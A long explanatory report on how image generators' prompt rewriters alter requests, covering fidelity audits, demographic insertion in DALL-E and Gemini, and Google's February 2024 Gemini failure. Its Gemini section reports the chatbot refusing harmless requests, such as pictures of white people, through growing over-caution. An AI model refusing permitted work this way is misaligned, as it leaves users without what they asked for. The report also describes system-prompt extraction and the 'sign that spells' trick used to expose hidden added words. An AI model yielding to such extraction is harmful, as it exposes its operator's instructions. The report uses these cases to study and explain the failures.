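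The floating water is clearly wrong for a science textbook, but it may be exactly what the user wanted for a surrealist poster, and correcting it then would be the same mistake that Wan and colleagues describe. The prompt is the same in both cases, so no automatic check can determine whether the water is an error without information about the user's purpose.

### What the common measures miss

Each common measure of fidelity covers part of the problem:

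| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token sort ratio | The words of the two prompts | One added word that changes the whole picture |
| CLIP similarity | The picture and a target picture | Most requests, because they have no target |
| Questions drawn from the prompt | The picture and each stated requirement | Additions that the questions don't mention |
| Preference score | How much people would like the picture | An attractive picture of the wrong thing |

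The question method is the most useful for auditing a rewriter, because a failed question shows which detail was lost. However, it can miss details the rewriter added. A picture of the potato kings with two human bystanders could pass every question about crowns, thrones and farms. Betker and colleagues' test of DALL-E 3 had the same weakness because it ignored unmentioned objects. An auditor should therefore also list what the revised prompt contains and check whether the original called for it.

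Some checklist questions depend on others. If a picture has no hat, counting "Is the hat red?" as a second failure exaggerates the loss. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark for leading image generators, uses a checklist that accounts for this. Its results also support measuring fidelity and aesthetics separately, because checklists written for each prompt worked best for fidelity, while models trained on people's choices between pictures worked better for aesthetics.

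High benchmark scores don't guarantee satisfied users. Boogu's developers compared six recent generators and found that GPT-Image-2, which people liked best in public votes, ranked in the middle on GenEval and DPG-Bench.

### A test procedure

The following procedure combines these methods. It needs a sample of real prompts, including short, long and fantastical ones and some that ask for text in the picture.

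1. **Record the goal.** Ask each user to write down what the picture is for and what it must and must not contain, before they see any result. This separates the surrealist from the textbook author.
2. **Compare the prompts.** Break the original into separate facts, including any that it clearly implies, such as who could have been present in a historical scene. Mark each fact as kept or lost in the revised prompt, and count a contradicted fact as lost. Then list everything new, and mark each item as filling a gap or as an unrequested addition.
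3. **Generate from both prompts.** Make several pictures from each, with the same generator and settings, and check them against the original facts. The rewriter must really be off for the original prompt. Jahani and colleagues' control arm shows that telling a rewriter to change nothing is not enough, so the auditor should confirm that the generator received the exact text.
4. **Have users choose.** Show each user one picture from each prompt, without labels and in random order, and ask which is closer to the goal they wrote down. A separate question can ask which one looks better.
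5. **Report the groups separately.** Split the results by type of prompt. Safety edits change the meaning on purpose, so they also need their own group.

Auditors need to repeat step 2 a few times for each prompt, because the same request can produce different revisions. They can't do this step if the system has no revised prompt to inspect. For example, Abdulrahman and colleagues trained an image generator's text encoder, which turns words into numbers, to imitate the effect of a rewriter. Their system never wrote a new prompt, but it matched the rewriter on prompts that only needed detail and kept 41% of the rewriter's gain on reasoning prompts. An auditor can only compare such a system's pictures with those from the unmodified encoder.

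### A worked example

All the prompts and numbers in this example are invented.

A user wants a funny cover for a children's book and writes, "Three snowmen playing chess in a desert at noon, no people." In the stated goal, the user adds that the joke is that the snowmen aren't melting. The rewriter returns, "Three cheerful snowmen play chess at a wooden table on a snowy plain at midday. The sky is pale blue, a penguin keeps score, and a young woman in a red scarf looks on."

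| Result | Facts | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Snowmen, three of them, chess, noon | 4 of 6 |
| Lost | Desert (now a snowy plain), no people (now a woman) | 2 of 6 |
| New, fills a gap | Cheerful faces, a table, the color of the sky | 3 |
| New, unrequested | The penguin | 1 |

The revised prompt keeps 67% of the facts but drops the desert, and the joke doesn't work without it. The auditor should therefore ask the user which facts are essential and count the loss of any of them as a failure, whatever percentage of the facts survives.

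Next, the auditor makes ten pictures from each prompt and checks six facts in each, for 60 checks per prompt. The original prompt passes 48 checks (80%), and most of its failures are pictures with too many snowmen. The revised prompt passes 39 (65%). Its pictures nearly always have three snowmen, but they lose the original idea because they also have snow on the ground and a woman watching.

One prompt says little about a rewriter, so the auditor repeats the test with 200 users, each with their own prompt and goal:

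| Prompts | Revised closer to goal | Original closer to goal | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 short | 66 (55%) | 36 (30%) | 18 (15%) |
| 80 detailed | 20 (25%) | 48 (60%) | 12 (15%) |
| All 200 | 86 (43%) | 84 (42%) | 30 (15%) |

The rewriter helps people who wrote short prompts and hurts those who wrote detailed ones, so overall it seems to make no difference. Chance alone would rarely produce the split in either group. The operator could send detailed prompts to the generator unchanged. If users then made the same choices on the short prompts, the revised pictures would win 66 to 36, and the 80 people with detailed prompts would get the pictures they had asked for.

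## Deciding when to add gender and ethnicity

When a prompt such as "a scientist" doesn't specify gender or ethnicity, the image generator has to choose them, and its defaults are often badly skewed. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, made 50 pictures of "a scientist" with each of four generators. About 30% of real scientists are women, but Stable Cascade drew no women and Stable Diffusion XL drew them in 4% of its pictures.

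Generators can also exaggerate real inequality. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) found that an automated classifier labeled 99% of the software developers in Stable Diffusion's images as white, compared with 56% of real software developers in the US. Generators also tend to give darker skin to people in low-status jobs. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) tested a version of Stable Diffusion that gave dark skin to under 2% of people in high-status jobs and over 48% of those in low-status jobs.

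Newer commercial generators still have strong demographic defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 with prompts such as "a person" and "someone". Both generators' images skewed by gender, race and skin tone, but in different ways. An operator who leaves prompts unchanged therefore accepts the defaults of the generator they use.

A rewriter can make the skew worse even without a policy on depicting people. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators that use a language model to interpret the prompt with four that don't. The first four produced more skewed pictures, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The researchers got better evidence by removing the system prompt from the language-model systems, after which the systems' decoded internal text contained far fewer gendered words.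 Before adding instructions to correct a skew, an operator should check whether its existing instructions are causing it.

### The words on DALL-E 2's signs

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied it at the "system level" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI said users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. It didn't publish the underlying rates, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure also doesn't measure whether users got the pictures they wanted.

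OpenAI didn't explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that the Twitter user Andy Baio tried the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement. DALL-E 2 drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes a similar test by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. His prompt, "a person holding a sign that says", produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". OpenAI's system had probably added the word to the end of the prompt, and the generator used it as the missing text.

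A spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that OpenAI added a race and gender to prompts about generic people, "with weights based on the world's population".

Offert and Phan objected that the technique "did not fix the model but the user", and they were right that the generator's own defaults remained. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 now drew varied people for occupations but still drew a man and a woman for "a happy couple". When they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the visibly disabled person seemed to be listening to somebody else. However, adding words to prompts let OpenAI change the pictures of people in common jobs without retraining the generator.

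### Finding the under-specified person

When a prompt didn't specify a person's gender or ethnicity, DALL-E 3's rewriter added them as part of a full description of the person. The image generator is less likely to render the words as text on a sign when they appear in such a description.

This design depends on detecting the right prompts. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had four language models rewrite 41 prompts to reduce bias. Five of the prompts came from viral posts about historically inaccurate pictures, and another five were long, detailed ones from an online community. The table combines some of his cases with others from OpenAI and from Hammad and Sowah.

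| Request | What the rewriter did | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny potato kings | Added a Filipino man and a white woman | The scene had no people |
| Two people from "The Bank of the People" with "we the people" signs | Failed to vary the people | Their gender and ethnicity were open |
| "A Doctor", with an instruction not to modify the prompt | Described a Middle Eastern man in his 40s | The user had declined any changes |
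| The king of England | Mistral made three of four kings female | The title already gave the gender |
| A photo of one person | Some models asked for "a diverse group" | The user wanted one person |

The language models handled most of Peinl's historical prompts correctly but often changed the detailed ones against the user's wishes. An operator who tests only short prompts would miss these changes.

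OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) includes a test of prompts that imply a group's demographics without stating them, such as "the founding fathers". The pictures matched the expected attributes 92% of the time for DALL-E 3 and 97% of the time for GPT-4o's built-in image generator. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts.

A rewriter should also check each attribute separately. Park and colleagues' FairPro does this by having the language model write a new system prompt for each request. For "a female data engineer", FairPro keeps the gender and varies only what the user left open, such as age and ethnicity. It reduced the skew at every level of prompt detail, and the GenEval score of one generator, Qwen-Image, fell only slightly, from 0.877 to 0.874.

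### What insertion achieves

Peinl's results for job prompts show that insertion can work. His set included nine jobs that generators tend to depict as male and five that they tend to depict as female. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made four pictures for each:

| Who wrote the final prompt | Women | People of color | Job prompts with only one gender pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 39.0% | 25.4% | 12 |
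| ChatGPT | 46.6% | 56.9% | 1 |
| Claude | 44.1% | 54.4% | 0 |
| Llama | 45.9% | 47.5% | 7 |
| Mistral | 49.1% | 56.1% | 2 |

Much of the difference between rewriters doesn't show up in the overall share of women. That share was 45.9% with Llama and 46.6% with ChatGPT, yet half of the job prompts still produced a single gender after Llama rewrote them. An auditor should therefore look at each prompt separately, although with only four pictures per prompt, a few of these differences may be due to chance.

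The rewriting was also slow. On the university's hardware, Llama needed about 20 seconds to analyze a prompt and rewrite it, longer than the 14 seconds the generator took to make four pictures. A smaller model, Phi-4, wrote prompts in 0.4 seconds but repeatedly included "diverse representation" in them, which makes no sense for a picture of one person.

Insertion can also overshoot. Hammad and Sowah's comparison covered 30 occupations, and DALL-E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of them:

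| Prompt | Women in DALL-E 3's pictures | Women in the real job |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist | 76% | About 30% |
| An AI researcher | 65% | 26% |
| A pilot | 73% | 5.8% |
| An astronaut | 83% | 16.9% |

Fifty pictures per prompt are too few to measure the share of women exactly, but a true rate of 30% would almost never produce 38 women in 50 pictures of scientists. The rewriter is the likely cause, because it added the person's gender to the prompt. For example, it changed "A Doctor" to a medical professional who was "South Asian in descent and a woman by gender".

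In OpenAI's own 2025 evaluation, by contrast, 86% of the individuals DALL-E 3 drew were men and 90% were white. The two studies used different prompts. Hammad and Sowah also used the API, while OpenAI's evaluation had a chat model call DALL-E 3 as a tool. Neither study isolates the reason for the gap, and a result from one product may not hold for another with the same generator.

OpenAI measured less skew in GPT-4o's image generator, which still drew men 79% of the time. The company's system cards for newer image models, *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), no longer include such figures.

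Language models are poor at making random choices in set proportions. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tests this by giving models US census shares for gender and ethnicity and asking for one image prompt at a time. A rewriter told to make half of all pilots women may still choose a woman most of the time. Ordinary software can make the random choice instead and pass the result to the rewriter.

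The generator can also respond unevenly to the added words. Nizam and Davis tested EntiGen, an earlier method that adds a phrase about diversity to the prompt. For low-status jobs, 92.9% of the generated people had dark skin, against a target of one third. The researchers think captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the generator reacts more strongly to words for dark skin.

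Their own method decides in advance how many pictures each group gets. They measure the result with

error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the target share for a skin-tone group and pᵢ is the share in the finished pictures. If the target is equal thirds and the pictures come out as 60% light, 30% medium and 10% dark, the error is about 0.127. The average error was 0.129 without any change to the prompt, 0.378 with EntiGen and 0.030 with the new method. Nizam and Davis didn't check whether the added words also changed clothing or backgrounds.

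### The DoFaiR benchmark

An instruction that improves pictures of doctors can ruin a picture of the Founding Fathers. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's pictures of people after errors of this kind. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, built the DoFaiR benchmark to measure the problem. They made its historical prompts in three steps:

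1. GPT-4o listed famous events from different periods and cultures, with three groups of participants for each.
2. Software searched Wikipedia for passages about the race or gender of each group.
3. GPT-4o read the passages and recorded which race or gender was most common in the group and which others were present.

The final set has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% correct.

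DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 then generated images of each group, with and without one of two phrases encouraging diversity. The first was "from diverse racial groups" or the equivalent for gender. The second was a statement that anyone could belong to the group, whatever their race or gender. The FairFace classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders.

Suppose everyone in the real group was white, but the picture has four Black faces, two white ones and one East Asian one. The benchmark's four measures would treat it as follows:

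- **Involved accuracy** is the share of the seven racial groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. Only the Black and East Asian faces are wrong, so the score is 5/7, or 71%.
- **Dominant accuracy** applies the same count to the most common group. The picture wrongly makes Black people the majority and white people a minority, so it also gets 5/7.
- **Involved F1** combines the same successes and errors in a way that gives more weight to the groups that are present.
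- **Diversity divergence** is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in reality, divided by seven. Here it is (3 − 1)/7, or 29%. The ideal is zero.

The paper's main result is that the diversity phrases increased divergence by 181.66% and reduced accuracy by 11.03%, both in relative terms. The first figure is the average of four increases for DALL-E 3: about 50% and 63% for race, and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases are large because divergence started at only 5.22%. DALL-E 3 drew about 1.3 racial groups too many per picture without the phrases and 2.1 too many with them.

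The 11.03% seems to refer to involved accuracy. The four drops for DALL-E 3 average 11.4%, or about eight percentage points. One phrase has the same four gender scores for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, which suggests a copying error, so the gender averages may be unreliable.

The comparison may also understate the damage from insertion. DALL-E 3's API rewrote prompts automatically, so even the "plain" prompts probably passed through OpenAI's rewriter, which may have added some of the 1.3 extra groups.

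Wan, Wu and colleagues tried three repairs. One told a language model to think step by step, another had it state the relevant facts from memory, and the third gave it Wikipedia passages to read before it wrote the prompt. These are DALL-E 3's scores with the phrase saying that anyone could belong to the group:

| Prompt | Race: involved accuracy | Race: divergence | Gender: involved accuracy | Gender: divergence |
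|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.90% | 18.98% | 78.36% | 5.22% |
| Diversity phrase | 56.39% | 31.01% | 69.72% | 21.13% |
| Phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 62.92% | 23.51% | 71.83% | 22.62% |
| Phrase and facts from memory | 60.89% | 26.28% | 78.08% | 10.38% |
| Phrase and Wikipedia lookup | 69.46% | 14.40% | 79.25% | 0.94% |

Looking up the facts more than made up for the loss. Reasoning alone helped less because the model could recognize that only men took part in an event and still plan to add women. With the other phrase, looking up facts again worked best for race, but recalling them from memory worked better for gender.

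Even after lookup, the pictures had about one racial group too many. The test also favors this method, because the researchers used the same Wikipedia search to create the correct answers. A rewriter would probably do worse on events that Wikipedia covers poorly.

### Choosing a target

When a prompt leaves a person's gender or ethnicity open, the operator needs a target for how often each group should appear. The target applies across many pictures, because a single picture of one nurse can't show a proportion.

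| Target | Best argument for it | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| World population | No country becomes the default for everyone else | The mix matches almost no real place |
| Local population | Users see a society they recognize | The picture may be set somewhere else |
| Actual profession | The pictures show the job as it is | They repeat past exclusion |
| Equal shares | Every group appears, and the result is easy to check | The shares depend on how the operator defines the groups |
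| The user's preference | The user knows what the picture is for | Some users will want to exclude people |
| Asking the user | An answer replaces a guess | Questions slow down people who just want a picture |

OpenAI used the world's population as its reference for gender and ethnicity in DALL-E 2. It later acknowledged that DALL-E 3's defaults might not match any specific culture or region, and in 2025 said it eventually wanted defaults more localized to the user. Meta's Emu generator already seemed to use location. When Hammad and Sowah requested pictures of a politician from a phone with a Pakistani number, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. The flag would suit a user writing about Pakistan's elections but not one writing about Ghana's.

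Matching the real makeup of a profession can produce very different pictures for different jobs. According to Peinl, women became more than half of Germany's doctors in 2022 but make up less than 3% of its professional firefighters. The real share suits a report on the fire service, but using it in a school careers poster would discourage girls from the job. For many other prompts, there are no reliable figures. Nizam and Davis chose not to use arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime" because the records partly reflect how the police work.

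Equal shares are less neutral than they seem, because they depend on how the operator divides people into groups. Asian people make up 6.49% of the US population in the census figures used in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. With that paper's five ethnic categories, equal shares would raise their share to 20%. FairFace has seven categories and counts East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people separately, so the same rule would give Asian people a combined 43%.

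Preferences work best when users can see and change them. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, 2023) presents a tool that displays the gender, race and age of the people an image generator draws and lets users change the share of each group. In an 18-person study, the tool helped participants make pictures that reflected their own views. Most users of an ordinary product will probably never open such a tool, so the operator still needs a default.

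Matching the local population is the most defensible default for everyday requests. It makes about half of the people women without reproducing each profession's historical gender imbalance, and splitting an ethnic group into smaller categories doesn't change the group's total share. Its main weakness is that small minorities rarely appear. An operator who finds this unacceptable can set a minimum share for them and publish it.

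### A decision procedure

The following steps put the user's wishes and the facts before any target:

1. **Look for people.** If the picture has no people whose gender or ethnicity would be visible, add nothing.
2. **Keep what the user chose.** Check each attribute separately, and respect a request to leave the prompt unchanged.
3. **Check the context.** A title, place, period or historical event may settle an attribute. Look up the facts if necessary.
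4. **Check for a real group.** If the picture will represent particular people, ask the user who they are. A population target can't answer that.
5. **Draw from the target.** For anything still open, have software choose at random from the published shares and pass the choice to the rewriter.
6. **Measure the pictures.** Compare the finished pictures with the target, both overall and for each prompt, because the generator may not follow the words evenly.

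Suppose a user in the US types "a nurse at work". The prompt includes a person, but neither its words nor the context determines gender or ethnicity, so the procedure reaches step 5. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 for gender. The census share of men is 49.49%, so any number below 0.4949 means a man, and a draw of 0.31 makes the nurse male. The software then makes a second draw for ethnicity. Numbers up to 0.5746 mean non-Hispanic white, and numbers from there to 0.7748 mean Hispanic, so a draw of 0.64 makes him Hispanic. The software passes "Hispanic man" to the rewriter, which writes it into the prompt.

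Over many requests, about half the nurses will be men, whereas the four generators in Hammad and Sowah's study together drew women 91.5% of the time. If the user wants the picture for a report on today's nursing workforce, the operator should use figures for the profession instead of an even split.

If a user asks for a medieval king, the title "king" settles the gender at step 3. The period means the rewriter shouldn't draw the ethnicity from a modern population, but it doesn't settle the ethnicity, since there were medieval kings in Mali as well as in England. If the user names a country, the rewriter should look up who ruled there. If not, a chat product can ask where the king lived. An API without a conversation should leave the ethnicity out of the prompt, although the generator may then draw a European by default. In a fantasy story, no historical fact limits who can be king, so the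 user can ask for anyone.

**A company's own staff.** A manager asks for a picture of "our team of eight in the office" for the company's website. Step 4 applies because visitors will assume the picture shows real employees. If the rewriter chose genders and ethnicities to match the local population, it could make an all-male team look mixed or leave out the only Black employee. The rewriter should ask for a description of the team or suggest a photograph. If the manager doesn't want to give details, it can offer a picture of the office without people.

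## The Gemini failure of February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Three weeks later, it stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Gemini had drawn popes, American Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers with historically inaccurate races or genders, and had refused harmless requests for pictures of white people. Google explained the failure in general terms but didn't publish the instructions behind it, so the details come from outside tests, users' experiments and unnamed insiders.

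### From launch to return

*Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that on Wednesday, February 21, users of the social network X began posting Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers as people of color. One user complained that asking for more historical accuracy made the results less accurate. Plain requests were enough to produce such pictures. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) shows what Gemini drew when asked for an illustration of a German soldier in 1943 and for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king".

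Google admitted the same day that Gemini was "missing the mark". On Thursday morning, February 22, the company paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published Google's explanation on February 23.

The following Monday, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back in "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", as NBC Boston reported. Google announced its return six months later, on August 28, 2024, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* said that a new generator, Imagen 3, would create the images of people, and that access would at first be limited to Advanced, Business and Enterprise subscribers, in English only. Gemini would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, pictures of minors, or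 excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

### How the pictures went wrong

Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that Gemini took the user's request, added its own interpretation and sent the result to Imagen 2, which generated the pictures. The reporter tried similar prompts about medieval England in ImageFX, another Google tool that uses Imagen 2 but without Gemini, and got historically plausible pictures. The test was small and informal, and ImageFX may have had instructions of its own, but the result suggests that the problem came from the layer between the user and the generator.

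Google confirmed two causes. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. That tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan didn't specify whether the tuning worked through a system prompt, extra training or words added to each request.

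Ars Technica reported that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into users' prompts before they reached the image generator. Part of the evidence came from an X user who claimed to have gotten Gemini to describe the system. Users also reused the sign trick that had exposed the words added to DALL-E 2 prompts. A request for a medieval English king "with a sign that says" reportedly produced a sign reading "black african".

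The sign is better evidence than a chatbot's description of its own instructions, because the words on the sign probably came from the text that reached the generator. The chatbot generates its description like any other text, and it may be guessing. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* quotes the reasonable answer Gemini gave when the journalist Casey Newton asked it why chatbots add diversity to prompts. But a language model could have produced that answer from public discussion of DALL-E, without access to Google's rules.

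*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes attempts to extract the instructions of Bard, as Gemini was then called, by asking for them in several languages. The extracted versions all described Bard as a large language model from Google, trained on a massive dataset and able to translate and write. Their wording differed, perhaps partly because the researchers had to translate the replies back into English. This agreement supports the gist of the extracted prompt but not its exact words. The evidence for DALL-E 3's instructions was stronger because different accounts obtained the same text.

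The chatbot may also never have had the rewriting rules. In Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear*, unnamed people close to the project describe a separate, smaller language model that only rewrote image prompts. Google had reportedly trained it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, on examples written by a third model that followed a diversity policy several pages long. A rewriter trained this way can follow a policy without having it in a system prompt, so questioning the chatbot might reveal nothing about the rewriter's rules. Google hasn't confirmed this account, and the outlet was one of its harshest critics. The technical description is still plausible, because it fits Raghavan's reference to "tuning" and fine-tuning is an ordinary way to build a small rewriter.

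### Why insertion and refusal failed together

Google presented the wrong insertions and the wrong refusals as separate faults. Newton thought the rewriting had also caused the refusals. Public evidence doesn't settle whether it did, but both faults involve the same mistake about whether the user had already decided what the person should look like.

Suppose a user asks for a Viking and gets a group of varied ethnicities, because the rewriter treated a historical request as if it left ethnicity open. The user then asks for "a white Viking", which would normally solve the problem, but an over-cautious system treats any mention of race as sensitive and refuses. The refusal takes away the user's easiest way to correct the rewriter's insertion. According to Raghavan, Gemini should have followed such instructions, and he gave the examples "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian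 with a dog".

A one-sided definition of failure could produce both faults. If a team counts only uniform or offensive pictures as errors, it won't record an error when the system adds diversity to the wrong scene or refuses a harmless request. Each round of tuning can then make both faults worse. Whether this happened at Google is unknown, but any operator can check whether its own error reports leave out these cases.

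### Tests that would have caught it

Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*). Bloomberg's sources similarly said, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), that several internal reviews took place before launch but that Google didn't test all the ways the feature might produce unexpected results.

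The insiders quoted by Pirate Wires said instead that the team had been warned about "overdiversification" before launch. If they were right, more testing wouldn't have been enough unless Google also had a rule that a failed test delays the release.

The necessary tests were simple:

| Type of prompt | Example | Correct result | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | A person walking a dog | A range of people across many pictures | Skewed defaults |
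| Race stated | A white veterinarian, then a Black one | The person requested, with equal refusal rates | Wrong refusal |
| Historical group | German soldiers in 1943 | People who fit the time and place | Wrong insertion |
| Title with a known history | A medieval pope | A man | Wrong insertion |
| Correction | "Make it historically accurate" | A more accurate second picture | No way to repair an error |

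A small sample would have been enough to reveal the faults. If a fault affects a share p of pictures and each picture is independent, the chance that it is absent from all n test pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test of ten pictures would miss a fault that affects half of all pictures only about once in a thousand tries, and a test of 20 would miss a fault that affects one in five only about 1% of the time. Gemini's faults were probably more frequent than that. Platformer cites a report by the newsletter Stratechery that the chatbot seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men.

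A test also needs to penalize diversity where it is inaccurate, because a measure that only rewards variety would have scored a racially mixed group of Nazi soldiers as a success. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) introduced DivBench to address this by checking for too much diversity as well as too little. DoFaiR makes a similar check for historical groups. Both appeared after the Gemini failure, but Google could have written its own short list of historical prompts to test.

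Google reported that the refusals increased over time, so a single test before launch might still have missed them. An operator should rerun the whole test set after every change to the rewriter, the filters or the chat model.

### Good default, political bias or crude patch

Google never gave up the aim of showing varied people. During the outcry, Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote that Google would keep varying them for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and would adjust its handling of historical prompts. Newton made a practical argument for variety: users often don't tell a chatbot who they are or whom they expect to see, so several different pictures improve the chance that one will suit them. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, also thought the instruction was reasonable for a worldwide audience and said Google most likely hadn't anticipated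 the historical errors. These are good arguments for varying the people shown for open-ended prompts, but they don't justify changing the race of soldiers in a real army.

It isn't always obvious which kind of prompt the user has written. In a user study reported in *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), some participants preferred deliberately diverse pictures because they seemed truer to the subject, while many others worried about factual errors. One participant approved of a mixed crowd worshiping Jesus because "that's just how it is". That crowd is realistic in a picture of Christians today but doubtful in one of first-century Galilee. The paper concludes that context matters more than a fixed trade-off between diversity and accuracy.

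Other people saw political bias. Reason (2024) wrote that Gemini couldn't depict events "without forcing relevant characters to be nonwhite" and considered the criticism deserved. The critics had two strong points: nearly all the reported errors ran in one direction, and Google hid the changes from users. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI certification body ForHumanity, told Tom's Guide that a diversity filter might be illegal after recent court rulings against affirmative action. That is a stretch, because the best-known of those rulings concerned university admissions, not images.

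The evidence that Google meant to falsify history is weak. Albergotti (2024) argued in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* that nobody at Google had set out to make the Pope a woman or the Vikings Black, and that an attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong. Quartz reported that Brin said Google didn't know why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and hadn't intended it. The pictures of Nazi soldiers also worked against any progressive purpose. The Verge pointed out that some of the images effectively erased the history of racial and gender discrimination.

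Even if every historical error was an accident, Google chose to diversify its pictures and chose not to show users the added text, so the objection to secrecy still holds. A user who could see "South Asian" in the revised prompt would have known why the king looked that way and could have asked Gemini to remove those words.

A third group saw the prompt rewriting as a crude patch for skewed training data. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Newton that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant". He thought the problem was solvable, but that Google probably hadn't given its staff the resources to solve it in the time available.

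Baum and Villasenor's tests of DALL-E 3 in *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) show how unreliable such a patch can be. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewriter added the word "diverse", but slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed a visibly diverse group. When they asked for just "rich people", the revised prompt didn't mention diversity. They also made 20 pictures of "a successful person". None of the revised prompts specified age, gender or ethnicity, and every picture seemed to show a young white man. A patch like this can therefore miss the prompts where the generator's defaults are most skewed, as well as change prompts that don't need it, as Gemini's did.

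Better training data would change the defaults themselves. Newton mentioned that Adobe had paid photographers to take thousands of pictures for its Firefly generator, but doubted that other companies would want to pay for such data.

The crude patch is the best-supported explanation, because Meta's Imagine generator had similar faults. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) includes Imagine pictures that show the Founding Fathers as people of color and a group of colonial Americans as Asian girls. Ars Technica had noticed signs of added diversity in Imagine in December 2023, two months before Gemini's failure. OpenAI's early results were sometimes awkward too, but it was a smaller company then and had time to refine its instructions with less public attention. These similarities suggest that the historical errors came from a shared technique rather than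 a plan peculiar to Google, though politics may still have influenced which defaults the companies chose to correct.

### What Google changed

On February 27, 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's text and image responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". He promised better launch procedures, stronger evaluations and more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. That April, he announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google would move its Responsible AI teams from the research division to Google DeepMind, closer to the people building the models. The company was also standardizing its launch requirements for AI features.

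When Google resumed generating pictures of people in August, it credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and clear product principles. It published no test results with the announcement, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the rewriter and how much from the new generator. The ban on photorealistic pictures of identifiable people may also have reduced errors by excluding some requests for famous historical figures.

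Google's later models work differently. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), the image model released in November 2025 is based on Gemini 3 Pro, a general reasoning model. Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)* describes a default "thinking" step, in which the model plans the composition before it draws, and an option to use Google Search. Looking up facts helped in the DoFaiR tests, so the newer design could avoid the mistakes of 2024, but Google's descriptions don't show how often the model uses planning or search to do so.

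Google may also have changed how the chatbot handles refusals. In August 2025 a blogger asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for its instructions and received a long text, but couldn't tell whether it was real (*Did Gemini 2.5 accidentally leak its prompt to me?*, 2025). A Chinese-language article, *Gemini 2.5 Flash / Nano Banana 系统提示词泄露*, quotes instructions for the chatbot to act as a "request router" that passes on every image request and leaves the safety decision to a separate system. If the text is genuine, this rule would stop the chatbot from refusing a request just because it mentions race. The evidence is no stronger than the extraction claims of 2024.

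Criticism of the later models has focused on other problems. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* found skewed defaults in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which is the problem that insertion was supposed to solve. No later Gemini model seems to have caused a comparable outcry over altered history. In July 2025, politicians and journalists discussing "woke AI" still used the February 2024 pictures as their standard example.

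### Congress and the 2025 executive order

The pictures quickly became a political issue. House Republicans shared the New York Post's front-page story about them with the caption "Joe Biden's America", and Newton expected the subject to reach a congressional hearing. In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Google's parent company, Alphabet (Goba, 2025, *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent*). The subpoena went far beyond image generators, seeking the company's communications with and about the executive branch for an investigation into whether the Biden administration had pressed technology companies to censor lawful speech.

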